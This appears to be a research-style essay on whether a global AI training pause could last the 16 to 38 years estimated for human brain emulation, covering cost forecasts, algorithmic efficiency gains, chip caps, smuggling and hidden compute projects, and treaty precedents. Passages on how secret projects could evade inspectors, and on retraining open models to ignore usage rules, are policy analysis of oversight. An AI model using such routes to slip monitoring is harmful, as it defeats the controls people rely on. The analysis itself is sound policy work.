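| 100 million | 6,000 | 500 | $5 billion to $10 billion |
| 10 billion | 600,000 | 50,000 | $0.5 trillion to $1 trillion |

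Nobody knows which row is right. If there are 1,000 kinds of neuron to study, each in ten states, with ten patterns of input and ten lengths of time, there are a million combinations. If hormone levels and neighbouring cells also matter, and each has ten settings, there are 100 million. The estimates also assume that neurons in a dish follow the same rules as neurons in a brain. If they don't, much of the work would have to move to living animals, which would be slower.

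Computers could instead simulate the molecules inside a synapse. A simulation shows every step of a change, so one might be worth 10 to 100 laboratory measurements. But simulating ten seconds in one dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron that receives a signal, takes about 2,400 hours on one processor core. Lasting changes unfold over minutes to hours. Even with efficient software for AI chips, one useful simulation might cost $20,000 to $2 million. Learning as much from simulations as from a million laboratory measurements could therefore cost $200 million to $200 billion, compared with $100 million in the laboratory. Better algorithms could make simulation cheaper than laboratory work.

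Most of this work would probably need to be done only once. People's brains seem to differ more in their wiring than in their update rules, so later emulations could reuse most of the results. Genetic differences might still require some new experiments with neurons grown from each person's own cells.

### What money can and cannot speed up

Doubling the number of microscopes and technicians would nearly halve the time a scan takes. Completing a scan in one year using expansion microscopy would take an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 people to process 1.2 million blocks of tissue. The chemical preparation would still take several weeks, however many people worked on it.

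More money also lets researchers run more cell experiments at once, but it doesn't make neurons mature faster. If growing the cells took three months, and testing them and analysing the results took another three, researchers could do only two rounds a year. The number of rounds matters because researchers would use the results of each one to decide what to measure in the next.

Training people for such a small field is also slow. Schons says much of the necessary skill comes from years or decades of hands-on practice. In one project, researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded a young zebrafish's brain activity and then imaged the same brain. Doing this took hundreds of attempts, and the project has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

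Working through a sequence of animals is the hardest part of the schedule to shorten. A team might discover that it had failed to record an important protein only after the scan had destroyed the brain. Schons warns that an accurate model might need hundreds of different molecular labels, so there would be many to miss. It makes sense to discover such mistakes in flies and mice, and a cautious programme would probably test monkeys before people.

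Recording every neuron in a mouse may not be possible until late this century, if ever, according to Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. Researchers would therefore need to learn from small animals how a neuron's shape and molecules determine its behaviour, then apply that knowledge to mammal brains they cannot fully record. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend this strategy, but call inferring function directly from structure an unsolved problem.

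### Published forecasts

Schons gives the most detailed forecast. He thinks an accurate emulation of a fly or a young fish could arrive in three to eight years for about $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these budgets and dates optimistic. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and the work could take ten years longer for the mouse and 20 to 50 years longer for the human. That would put the first human emulation between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

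Schons's figure of tens of billions is lower than the $100 billion he gives for a first human connectome alone. The connectome figure uses today's equipment prices, so the lower one probably depends on prices falling. He also expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people, in which case it would not have any one person's memories or character. The plan to choose trustworthy people and emulate them therefore needs a further advance that his dates don't include.

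The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, said in May 2026 that human emulation was "likely a few decades away". It repeated the range of three to eight years for the fly and fish. These aren't independent forecasts, because the institute was presenting the report that Schons led and one of the institute's own scientists co-wrote.

All of these dates effectively depend on funding rising above today's level. Emulation-specific funding is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. At $30 million a year, paying for a $1 billion mouse emulation would take 33 years, and a $30 billion human one would take 1,000. Schons's later dates make sense only if success with small animals attracts far more money. The Allen Institute says a human emulation would require "an unprecedented financial commitment". At today's funding, human emulation would be very unlikely this century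 unless costs fell enormously.

### How long a crash programme might take

A crash programme would have its money from the start and would build microscopes, train staff and study cells during the first animal work. The estimate below uses Schons's range for small animals. For larger animals, it allows four years per attempt: one to scan the brain, one to trace it and build the model, and two for testing and repairs. It allows five years per human attempt. In the fast case, every first attempt succeeds. In the slow case, success takes three attempts with mice, two with monkeys and two with humans.

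| Stage | Fast case | Slow case | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or fish that can learn | 3 years | 8 years | $0.1 billion | $1 billion |
| Update-rule experiments | Alongside the animal work | Alongside the animal work | $0.1 billion | $10 billion |
| Mouse | 4 years | 12 years | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Monkey | 4 years | 8 years | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Human | 5 years | 10 years | $30 billion | $300 billion |
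| **Total** | **16 years** | **38 years** | **About $33 billion** | **About $340 billion** |

The mouse and human costs range from Schons's figures to ten times those figures, with his "tens of billions" taken as $30 billion. The monkey costs are for a macaque, whose brain is roughly a fifteenth the volume of a human's. The high total is a little more than the cost of the Apollo programme, which Schons puts at about $300 billion in today's money.

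If the programme began in 2027, the first emulated person would arrive between about 2043 and 2065. The fast case is only a few years earlier than Schons's optimistic date, because he already assumes that funding will be available when the science is ready. A crash programme would help more by making the very late dates less likely. Skipping the monkey stage would save another four to eight years, at the risk of discovering serious mistakes in a human being.

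The range depends on four assumptions:

- Tracing software keeps improving during the pause, so that people no longer do most of the proofreading.
- Researchers can work out how mammalian neurons behave from their structure and molecules, without recording every neuron in the brain.
- The update rules take no more than about 100 million measurements to find.
- The programme can preserve one person's memories and character without a separate stage of research.

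If every experiment worked the first time, growing the cells, preparing the tissue and running the scans might take only about one of those 16 to 38 years. The rest is time for people to find out what they have misunderstood. Today's AI agents could shorten that time by writing software and helping to choose experiments. More capable agents might shorten it much further, but a pause would rule them out. If the second assumption is wrong, buying more microscopes wouldn't help, and the programme could run well past 38 years without producing an emulated person.

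## How a training ban weakens as training gets cheaper

Even a crash programme would take an estimated 16 to 38 years to produce the first emulated person, and governments would have to hold AI back the whole time. A limit on training runs weakens over those years because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations.

Suppose a developer has *G* times too little computing to train a given model, and the operations needed fall by a factor of *g* each year. The developer can train the model after

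*t* = ln *G* / ln *g* years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Logarithms grow slowly, so tightening a limit buys less time than one might expect. If training gets three times cheaper each year, making the limit ten times stricter adds only about two years.

### Sixteen chips and a frontier training run

The MIRI draft agreement would let anyone keep 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. In a year at half their rated speed, 16 H100s perform

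16 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.5 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

A frontier run of 10^26 FLOP is about 400 times larger than a run on the 16 chips. If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, the chips could match the frontier run after about 5.5 years. If it falls sixfold, they could match it after about 3.3 years. Limits on research might slow this progress tenfold, and closing the gap would then take about 55 or 33 years.

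The run would exceed 10^22 FLOP, so it would be illegal without approval, but inspectors would have no routine way of noticing it. However, it would only match a present-day model, and those have not caused a catastrophe. One reader of the draft made this point and suggested allowing about 64 chips, which would shorten the protection by 1.3 years at a threefold gain. Superintelligence might take far more computing than today's models, so the table includes a hypothetical run of 10^29 FLOP.

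| Size of run at today's efficiency | Threefold yearly gain | Sixfold yearly gain | Threefold, slowed tenfold | Sixfold, slowed tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, where the draft's ban begins | 1.3 years | 0.8 years | 13 years | 8 years |
| 10^26 FLOP, a frontier run | 5.5 years | 3.3 years | 55 years | 33 years |
| 10^29 FLOP, hypothetical | 12 years | 7 years | 117 years | 72 years |

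Governments would have to slow algorithmic progress three- to fivefold to keep a 10^26 FLOP training run out of reach for 16 years, and seven- to elevenfold to keep it out of reach for 38. The Plan A reader who thought regulation could at most halve the speed of progress would expect the limit to last 11 years at best.

The example leaves out several obstacles. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and training commonly takes about 16 bytes for each of a model's internal numbers, so 16 chips can hold a model with about 80 billion such numbers, far fewer than the largest systems have. A developer could keep some of the numbers in ordinary computer memory, but this would slow the run. The developer would also need good training data, and someone would have to discover the better methods, sometimes through experiments on large clusters. However, one of the draft's authors pointed out that an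 H100 works twice as fast in a less precise number format that developers now use for training. That would halve the gap to 200 and close it after 4.8 or 3.0 years.

Governments could lower the limit as methods improved, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2023. But if methods became three times as efficient each year, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years, and soon afterwards it would restrict ordinary computers. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) hope to exempt consumer machines from monitoring, but accept that this may be impossible if dangerous AI comes to need very little computing. They say the technology for monitoring these machines is far from ready.

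### How fast the cost is falling

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues. Barnett (2025) still treated it as current in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, but it is now best treated as outdated. Ho and different colleagues put the gain at about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025.

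To make such an estimate, researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, place models on a common scale of capability. The leading models gain about 0.6 units a year on this scale, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The researchers then use data on each model's training run to separate the effect of more computing from the effect of better software. The 2024 estimate relied instead on how well models predict text, so the change from three to six doesn't by itself show that progress sped up.

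An experiment with small models gives a lower rate. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. In runs of 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times. Multiplying these gives a 44-fold gain over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the 16 chips would need 9.5 years to catch up. The experiment does not measure gains from companies' secret methods or from methods that only help in large runs.

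A large share of the efficiency gains comes from better data, which makes a ban on algorithm research harder to enforce. Someone who filters web pages into a better training set may not look like an AI researcher, and nobody can withdraw the datasets that are already public.

The newest evidence suggests that progress has accelerated at the frontier. In November 2026, Pachocki released in *Perplexity and Intelligence* OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

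OpenAI may also have used more computing, so this doesn't mean that training is getting cheaper seven times as fast. The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers another explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, part of the jump came from clearing a backlog, which OpenAI can do only once. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who thinks more efficient use of computing is a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

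Figures from Anthropic support that view. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of training compute have usually been too high. If a frontier model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the 16 chips would start only 120-fold behind and catch up after 4.4 years at a threefold annual gain, or 2.7 years at a sixfold gain.

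Sixfold is therefore a better planning figure than threefold, and the true rate in 2026 may be higher. But these rates come from an industry with huge amounts of computing power and thousands of researchers, and a pause would take away much of both.

### Would a shortage of chips slow the research?

Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, tested this on past discoveries. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or their predecessors. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. He then counted how many of the experiments would have fitted under various caps.

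About half of the 36 innovations would have fitted under a cap of eight H100s, and about half under a cap equal to the computing used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that underlies modern language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight older chips. A laboratory could repeat them 250 times without reaching the MIRI draft's threshold for approval. Nine of the innovations needed almost no operations because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. One of these, ZeRO, still needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s because it was designed to spread a large model across many chips.

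Barnett concludes that caps on computing alone are "unlikely to dramatically slow AI algorithmic progress". Researchers short of chips would probably run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner.

His method probably understates the effect of a cap, however. Published papers leave out failed experiments and often omit later tests at large scale. The catalogue also excludes the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and everything developers do after pretraining. Experiments are also growing, and among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the number required rose about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continued to 2028, the typical innovation would need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, far more than the draft would allow outside monitored sites.

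Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives computing a larger role. He uses an equation from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

If this is right, cutting both labour and computing tenfold would slow progress tenfold. To get the same slowdown from one input alone, computing would have to be cut about 170-fold or labour about 66-fold. A team that went from 100,000 chips to 16 would progress about 50 times more slowly, which is hard to reconcile with Barnett's finding that half of past innovations needed eight chips or fewer. The unpublished failures may explain some of the difference. The equation is also a rough summary of how large companies work today, and nobody has tested it on a cut this large.

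Milder limits on research computing would achieve much less. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies shift chips from improving their models to serving customers. In their example, the share of computing used for capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 percent. By Greenblatt's equation, that would slow progress by a factor of only 1.7 if the total number of chips and the amount of labour stayed the same. Dean and Larsen think auditors could measure the shares to within about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat.

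### Models that already exist

In the example, the 16 chips train a model from scratch. Their owner could instead download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its internal numbers so that anyone can run or alter it. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Downloading it would save 20 years of training on the 16 chips.

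The draft would forbid further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP, but 16 chips running at half speed would reach that limit in about five months, and inspectors would not see them. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader objected that techniques discovered later might make open models dangerous long after their release. Governments could restrict new releases. Developers might also build models that users can't retrain, though Barnett and colleagues say the technology is not ready. Neither measure would affect copies people already have.

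Another participant wanted a complete ban on new models but was content to let people keep using the old ones. He thought widely used models probably wouldn't contribute to a loss of human control, however people combined them. That is plausible for the models as they are now, but it is less reassuring about what people could turn them into with better training methods in 10 or 20 years.

Existing AI can also help discover those methods. The draft assumed that the halt would come before AI could automate AI research, and in 2025 Scher and colleagues cited forecasts that put such automation between 2028 and 2033. How much AI already contributes is uncertain. METR (2026) gives two estimates of how much AI raises researchers' productivity, about twofold and about fourfold. Both are based on the researchers' own reports, and METR advises treating them with a great deal of caution. In Greenblatt's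 equation, these gains would make progress 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast.

Tadepalli reports that METR attributed 80 percent of the past year's acceleration at Anthropic to AI itself. He puts the share at less than 50 percent, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

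Suppose governments cut research computing a hundredfold, but the existing models that the draft would leave running increased research labour a hundredfold. By Greenblatt's equation, progress would then be about 1.6 times as fast as before the pause. This probably exaggerates the danger, because in the equation extra labour can make up for missing experiments without limit, whereas researchers eventually have to test their ideas.

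Barnett and colleagues suggest that developers use their specifications for model behaviour to forbid existing AIs from speeding up AI research. They say this needs no new technology. The prohibition would work best in monitored data centres, because someone with a private copy of an open model could train it to ignore the rule.

### Restricting the research and the chips

The draft would also restrict people. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to interview them and protect whistleblowers among them. Inspectors would check that approved training runs used only methods on a permitted list. The tenfold slowdown in the worked example would be about right if governments could prevent nine-tenths of the experiments and nine-tenths of the research labour, including work done by AI systems. How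 well the restrictions worked would depend on how the law defined the forbidden research.

A reader of *AI 2040* also wanted to stop researchers from sharing results. He pointed out that Google had published the transformer and its rivals had built businesses on it. The United States has long restricted publication about military radar, so he thought a similar rule for learning algorithms could work. One of the scenario's authors saw some benefit but worried that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. Another participant asked what would happen if Chinese and American officials oversaw each other's secret research and someone discovered a very efficient algorithm. Both governments would know the algorithm, and either could run it in secret.

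Chips are easier to control than ideas because only a few dozen advanced factories make them. Barnett and colleagues describe a worldwide moratorium on producing new AI chips. Rival countries could independently check that a factory had closed, using satellite images and its electricity use. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues cited projections that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. A moratorium would prevent only the growth that had not yet happened, so each year of delay makes it less useful. They think an early moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without a ban on algorithm research.

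The proposal in the *AI 2040* discussion to dismantle the chip industry would also destroy many of the chips already in use. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, destroying 99 percent of the world's AI chips would offset about two and a half years of algorithmic progress. The larger benefit would come from the time needed to rebuild the industry, which the proposer thinks would be 10 to 20 years, and from slower research in the meantime.

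### Hidden projects

All of these measures would be weaker if a government secretly kept a large stock of chips. The supplements to *AI 2040* estimate that a well-run Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. In the scenario, such a project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029, roughly half of which do AI research. According to Astral Codex Ten, the scenario's authors calculate that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gain a decisive advantage.

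One reader was baffled by this, because the scenario pauses AI only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. A co-author replied that the hidden project would have far less computing. Greenblatt's equation roughly supports this. With the same amount of labour and 200 times less computing, a year of progress would take about 11 years. But the estimate is sensitive to the exponent, and would fall to about five years if the exponent were 0.3 instead of 0.45.

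The hidden project would also benefit from anything published by researchers working legally. The authors say this is a main reason Plan A relies on adding chips, which a hidden project can't copy, instead of improving algorithms. They think inspectors would very probably discover a project of that size anyway, though they are less sure of this.

Even if the estimate is right, a little over a decade is too short for the emulation plan, which takes 16 years in its fast case. A complete shutdown would slow a hidden project, which would have fewer published ideas to borrow and, if chip production stopped, no way to replace worn-out chips. But it would also stop everyone else from advancing. A secret cluster of 100,000 H100s, which one *AI 2040* author considered a serious worry under a shutdown, could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 23 days at half its peak speed.

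The reader who proposed dismantling the chip industry thought spies would have a better than 70 percent chance of finding such a project, and that other countries would then bomb it. He expected neither the United States nor China to attempt one, because both would be afraid of AI. Another reader replied that each country would still gain an advantage by slightly exceeding the limit they had agreed on.

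People have already smuggled chips on this scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China through 2025 in violation of American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing power. Those smugglers only had to deceive American officials, while under a joint agreement the Chinese government would be expected to help find the chips. If it hid them instead, the United States would have to rely on sales records, electricity use and spies.

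As training gets cheaper, smaller groups could also run hidden projects. Astral Codex Ten warns that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, no agreement between distrustful countries can work, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Cheaper chips would make that happen sooner. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 30% a year. At that rate, the price of 16 H100-equivalents would fall from $500,000 to about $36,000 in ten years. A moratorium on chip production would probably prevent most of that drop, but it would not affect the chips already in private hands.

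## Whether governments would hold a pause for decades

Governments could also abandon a pause while it was still working. The emulation plan would need them to keep it going for the 16 to 38 years that a crash programme is estimated to take, and then until the emulated people had finished their work. As of December 2026, no government has started a pause, and the American president opposes even strong regulation.

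### The politics of late 2026

The White House's main agreement with the AI industry is voluntary. Six companies signed it with President Donald Trump on September 29, 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

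Trump worries that slowing down would help China. In September he told a reporter that he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). In November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026). A joint pause would hold China back too, but Scher and colleagues concede that the MIRI draft agreement would give up the American lead and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

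Some leaders of AI companies want to slow down without stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

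Amodei recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). The company has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, a delay Amodei called "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). A 30-year pause would be about 260 times as long as a six-week delay.

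In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further, proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. Their bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) gave it "long odds" in a Republican Congress. Sanders repeated the demand in a Senate speech in December (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). According to Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, he will have a Senate majority behind him when he tries again in January.

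On December 6, Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan called for an immediate pause on the most advanced models and on new data centres. She also wants a joint congressional committee like the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946 (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*).

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let a federal standards centre limit how fast AI capabilities grow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as the strongest of three serious bills on frontier AI, but most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. Congress also moves slowly. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trump could veto any bill passed before he leaves office in January 2029.

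| Measure | What it would hold back | For how long | Who it would bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nothing, though companies accept audits and controls | No waiting period | Six companies |
| Anthropic's own rule | Using a new model to build its successors | 14 days | One company |
| Amodei's recommendation | The same | 60 to 90 days | American companies, if Congress adopts it |
| SAFE AI Act | Growth in capabilities beyond a set limit | Until the regulator changes the limit | American companies |
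| Sanders and Casar's bill | The most advanced AI, and all superintelligence | Until federal rules exist, and permanently for superintelligence | American companies |
| MIRI draft agreement | Large training runs and some AI research | Potentially decades | All countries, as far as possible |

Sanders and Casar's ban would last long enough for emulation, but it would bind only one country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the deal elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

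UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries in November to agree on a global framework for AI risks within a year. Such a framework would have the global reach a pause needs, but it could manage risks without pausing frontier AI development.

The public may be more willing than politicians to restrict AI. Giella cites a Politico poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Voters also passed 46 of 47 local measures restricting data centres in November. This makes it easier to imagine a pause beginning, but opinion that changed this quickly could reverse several times in 30 years.

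### What made earlier bans last or fail

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the most encouraging precedent. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine have them. The treaty recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. Of the other four, Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, while North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

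The nuclear treaty lasted partly because bomb-grade uranium and plutonium are hard to make and inspectors can look for them. Members also got help with civilian nuclear power, and many had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. AI chips are similarly hard to make, and the MIRI draft would also let members keep using existing AI. But the nuclear treaty let the five strongest countries keep their weapons, with only a vague promise to disarm, whereas an AI pause would immediately bind the two countries with the most to gain from breaking it.

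The treaty's record also looks worse if a single failure is too many. Four countries have built their first nuclear explosives since 1970: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. (Israel probably did so earlier, and South Africa later dismantled its bombs.) That is one every 14 years. At a constant rate, the chance of getting through 30 years without another would be only 12 percent. Only North Korea had joined the treaty first, and counting it alone raises the chance to 59 percent, though both estimates rest on tiny samples. A pause on AI would probably have to prevent every failure, because even one country building an uncontrolled superintelligence could be fatal, while the world has survived four new nuclear powers.

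Nuclear testing shows how quickly an informal halt can end. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958. On August 30, 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume, and exploded a bomb two days later. The 1963 treaty that followed has held up better among its members. It banned tests in the air, under water and in space, which other countries could detect from far away. Members could still test underground. An AI training run leaves no fallout, so inspectors would need access to the chips or the buildings that house them.

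The ban on chemical weapons has survived repeated violations. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for inspections, took effect in 1997, and the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in 2023. Syria joined in 2013 but continued to use chemical weapons. Other members had little reason to follow, because poison gas is not very useful against a well-equipped army and most of them already had better weapons. If AI brings the advantages that Trump expects, one country's cheating would give every rival a strong reason to leave the pause.

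The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people and continued into the early 1990s. A secret AI project that lasted as long could run for longer than emulation would take to develop in the fast scenario.

Dozens of countries forbid human cloning, though there is no binding worldwide ban. Nobody is known to have cloned a person in the 30 years since the birth of Dolly the sheep, probably because cloning is dangerous for the child and offers little money or power to anyone. Individual scientists can still break such norms. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a Chinese court later imprisoned him.

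Shorter research moratoriums have usually had a narrower purpose. In 1974 biologists stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met in California the next February, agreed on safety precautions and resumed the experiments. In October 2014 the American government stopped funding some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. It resumed funding in December 2017 under a new review process. In both cases, researchers could continue once they had rules for containing a known hazard. Amodei's waiting periods are more like these moratoriums than like a pause for emulation.

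The closest political comparison may be arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union. Their 1972 treaty limiting missile defences lasted almost 30 years, and their treaty banning medium-range land-based missiles lasted 31. The United States withdrew from both. These were among the more successful deals between the two countries, and each lasted about as long as the middle of the range for how long emulation might take.

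### The chance of lasting long enough

If the risk that a pause collapses is the same every year, its chance of lasting *T* years is

*e*^(−*hT*),

where *h* is the yearly risk and *e* is about 2.718. For an even chance of lasting 30 years, *h* must be about 2.3 percent. The table shows how quickly the odds fall if the risk is higher.

| Yearly risk of collapse | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 16 years | Lasts 30 years | Lasts 38 years |
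|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 90% | 85% | 74% | 68% |
| 2.3 percent | 79% | 69% | 50% | 42% |
| 5 percent | 61% | 45% | 22% | 15% |
| 6.9 percent (an even chance of lasting ten years) | 50% | 33% | 12.5% | 7% |
| 10 percent | 37% | 20% | 5% | 2% |

One Plan A author estimates a 35 to 40 percent chance that a deal would fail within five years, which implies a yearly risk of 9 to 10 percent. If that risk stayed constant, a pause would have a 20 to 25 percent chance of lasting until emulation arrived in the fast case, and a 2 to 4 percent chance in the slow case. These figures don't include the time the emulated people would need for their work.

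Elections alone could use up much of the acceptable risk. A pause that began in early 2027 would have to survive eight American presidential elections to last until 2057. If each election independently had an 8.3 percent chance of producing a president who withdrew, the pause would have an even chance of surviving all eight. China would also have to stay in, probably under several leaders.

Binder used the same equation to work out what it would be worth to finish emulation sooner. The time saved matters only if the pause would have collapsed during it. If *D* is the time saved, the chance of this is roughly

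*hD* × *e*^(−*hT*).

Finishing emulation sooner helps little if the yearly risk of the pause collapsing, *h*, is very low, because the pause would probably have lasted anyway, or very high, because it would probably have collapsed before even the earlier date. The benefit is greatest when *h* = 1/*T*, where *T* is the length of the programme. Saving time *D* then raises the chance that the pause lasts long enough by *D*/(*eT*). For Binder's 12-month, AI-run programme, saving 0.3 months would add at most 0.9 percentage points to that chance.

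A programme run by people might take 30 years. With *h* = 1/30, or about 3.3 percent a year, a pause would have a 37 percent chance of lasting 30 years and a 43 percent chance of lasting 25. Finishing five years early would raise the chance that the pause lasts long enough by about 6.7 percentage points (6.1 by Binder's approximation). That is roughly seven times his maximum, mainly because it saves a sixth of the schedule instead of a fortieth.

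Making the pause more durable could help much more. If governments halved the yearly risk of collapse from 3.3 to 1.7 percent, the pause's chance of lasting 30 years would rise from 37 to 61 percent. To get the same improvement from speed alone, the emulation programme would have to finish in 15 years, slightly less than in the fast case. People who want emulation as the endgame should therefore care at least as much about treaties and inspections as about speeding up the research.

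### If the risk changes over time

The risk of a pause collapsing would probably change over time, although assuming a constant risk makes the arithmetic easier. The first years might be the most dangerous, because inspectors would be inexperienced and companies would be losing money they had expected to make. Later, investors and researchers would have moved on to other things. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty followed this pattern in one respect, in that it originally ran for 25 years and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

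On the other hand, the risk might rise. As training became cheaper, more countries and smaller groups could break the ban. The politicians who agreed to it out of fear would also retire, and their successors might see only its drawbacks.

| Yearly risk of collapse | Lasts 25 years | Lasts 30 years | Gain from finishing five years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 percent throughout | 43% | 37% | 7 points |
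| 10 percent for five years, then 1 percent | 50% | 47% | 2 points |
| 1 percent at first, doubling every ten years | 51% | 36% | 15 points |

If a pause had a 10 percent yearly risk of collapse in its first five years and that risk continued, it would have a 5 percent chance of lasting 30 years. If the risk instead fell to 1 percent after those five years, the chance would be 47 percent. Early instability is therefore a poor guide to how a pause would fare later. Speed matters most in the third case, where the last five years are the most dangerous.

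In wargames where people play the leaders of governments and companies during an imagined crisis, AI deals often broke down, according to the supporter of the slowdown who discussed the MIRI draft. This is a reason to worry about the first few years, but a game that compresses years into hours can't show whether a deal that had lasted 20 years would last ten more. Players also lose nothing real when they defect, so they may defect more readily than leaders would.

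If the pause broke down, governments could restore it. They would have less time to do so if companies had kept their chips, because companies could resume training immediately, using every improvement in method made during the pause. The equation treats any breakdown as permanent, which is too pessimistic if breakdowns are short and AI is still far from superintelligence.

### A pause that never ends

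Other critics fear that a pause would last too long. One critic put the chance that open-ended limits would delay advanced AI by more than ten years at 10 to 50 percent, and in 2023 described three ways this could happen. Governments might ban advanced AI with no end date. They might keep extending a temporary ban, much as Germany announced a three-month nuclear moratorium after the 2011 Fukushima accident and later closed all its nuclear plants. Or they might regulate so strictly that nobody could build advanced AI. The critic thought something like this had happened to American nuclear power, whose capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

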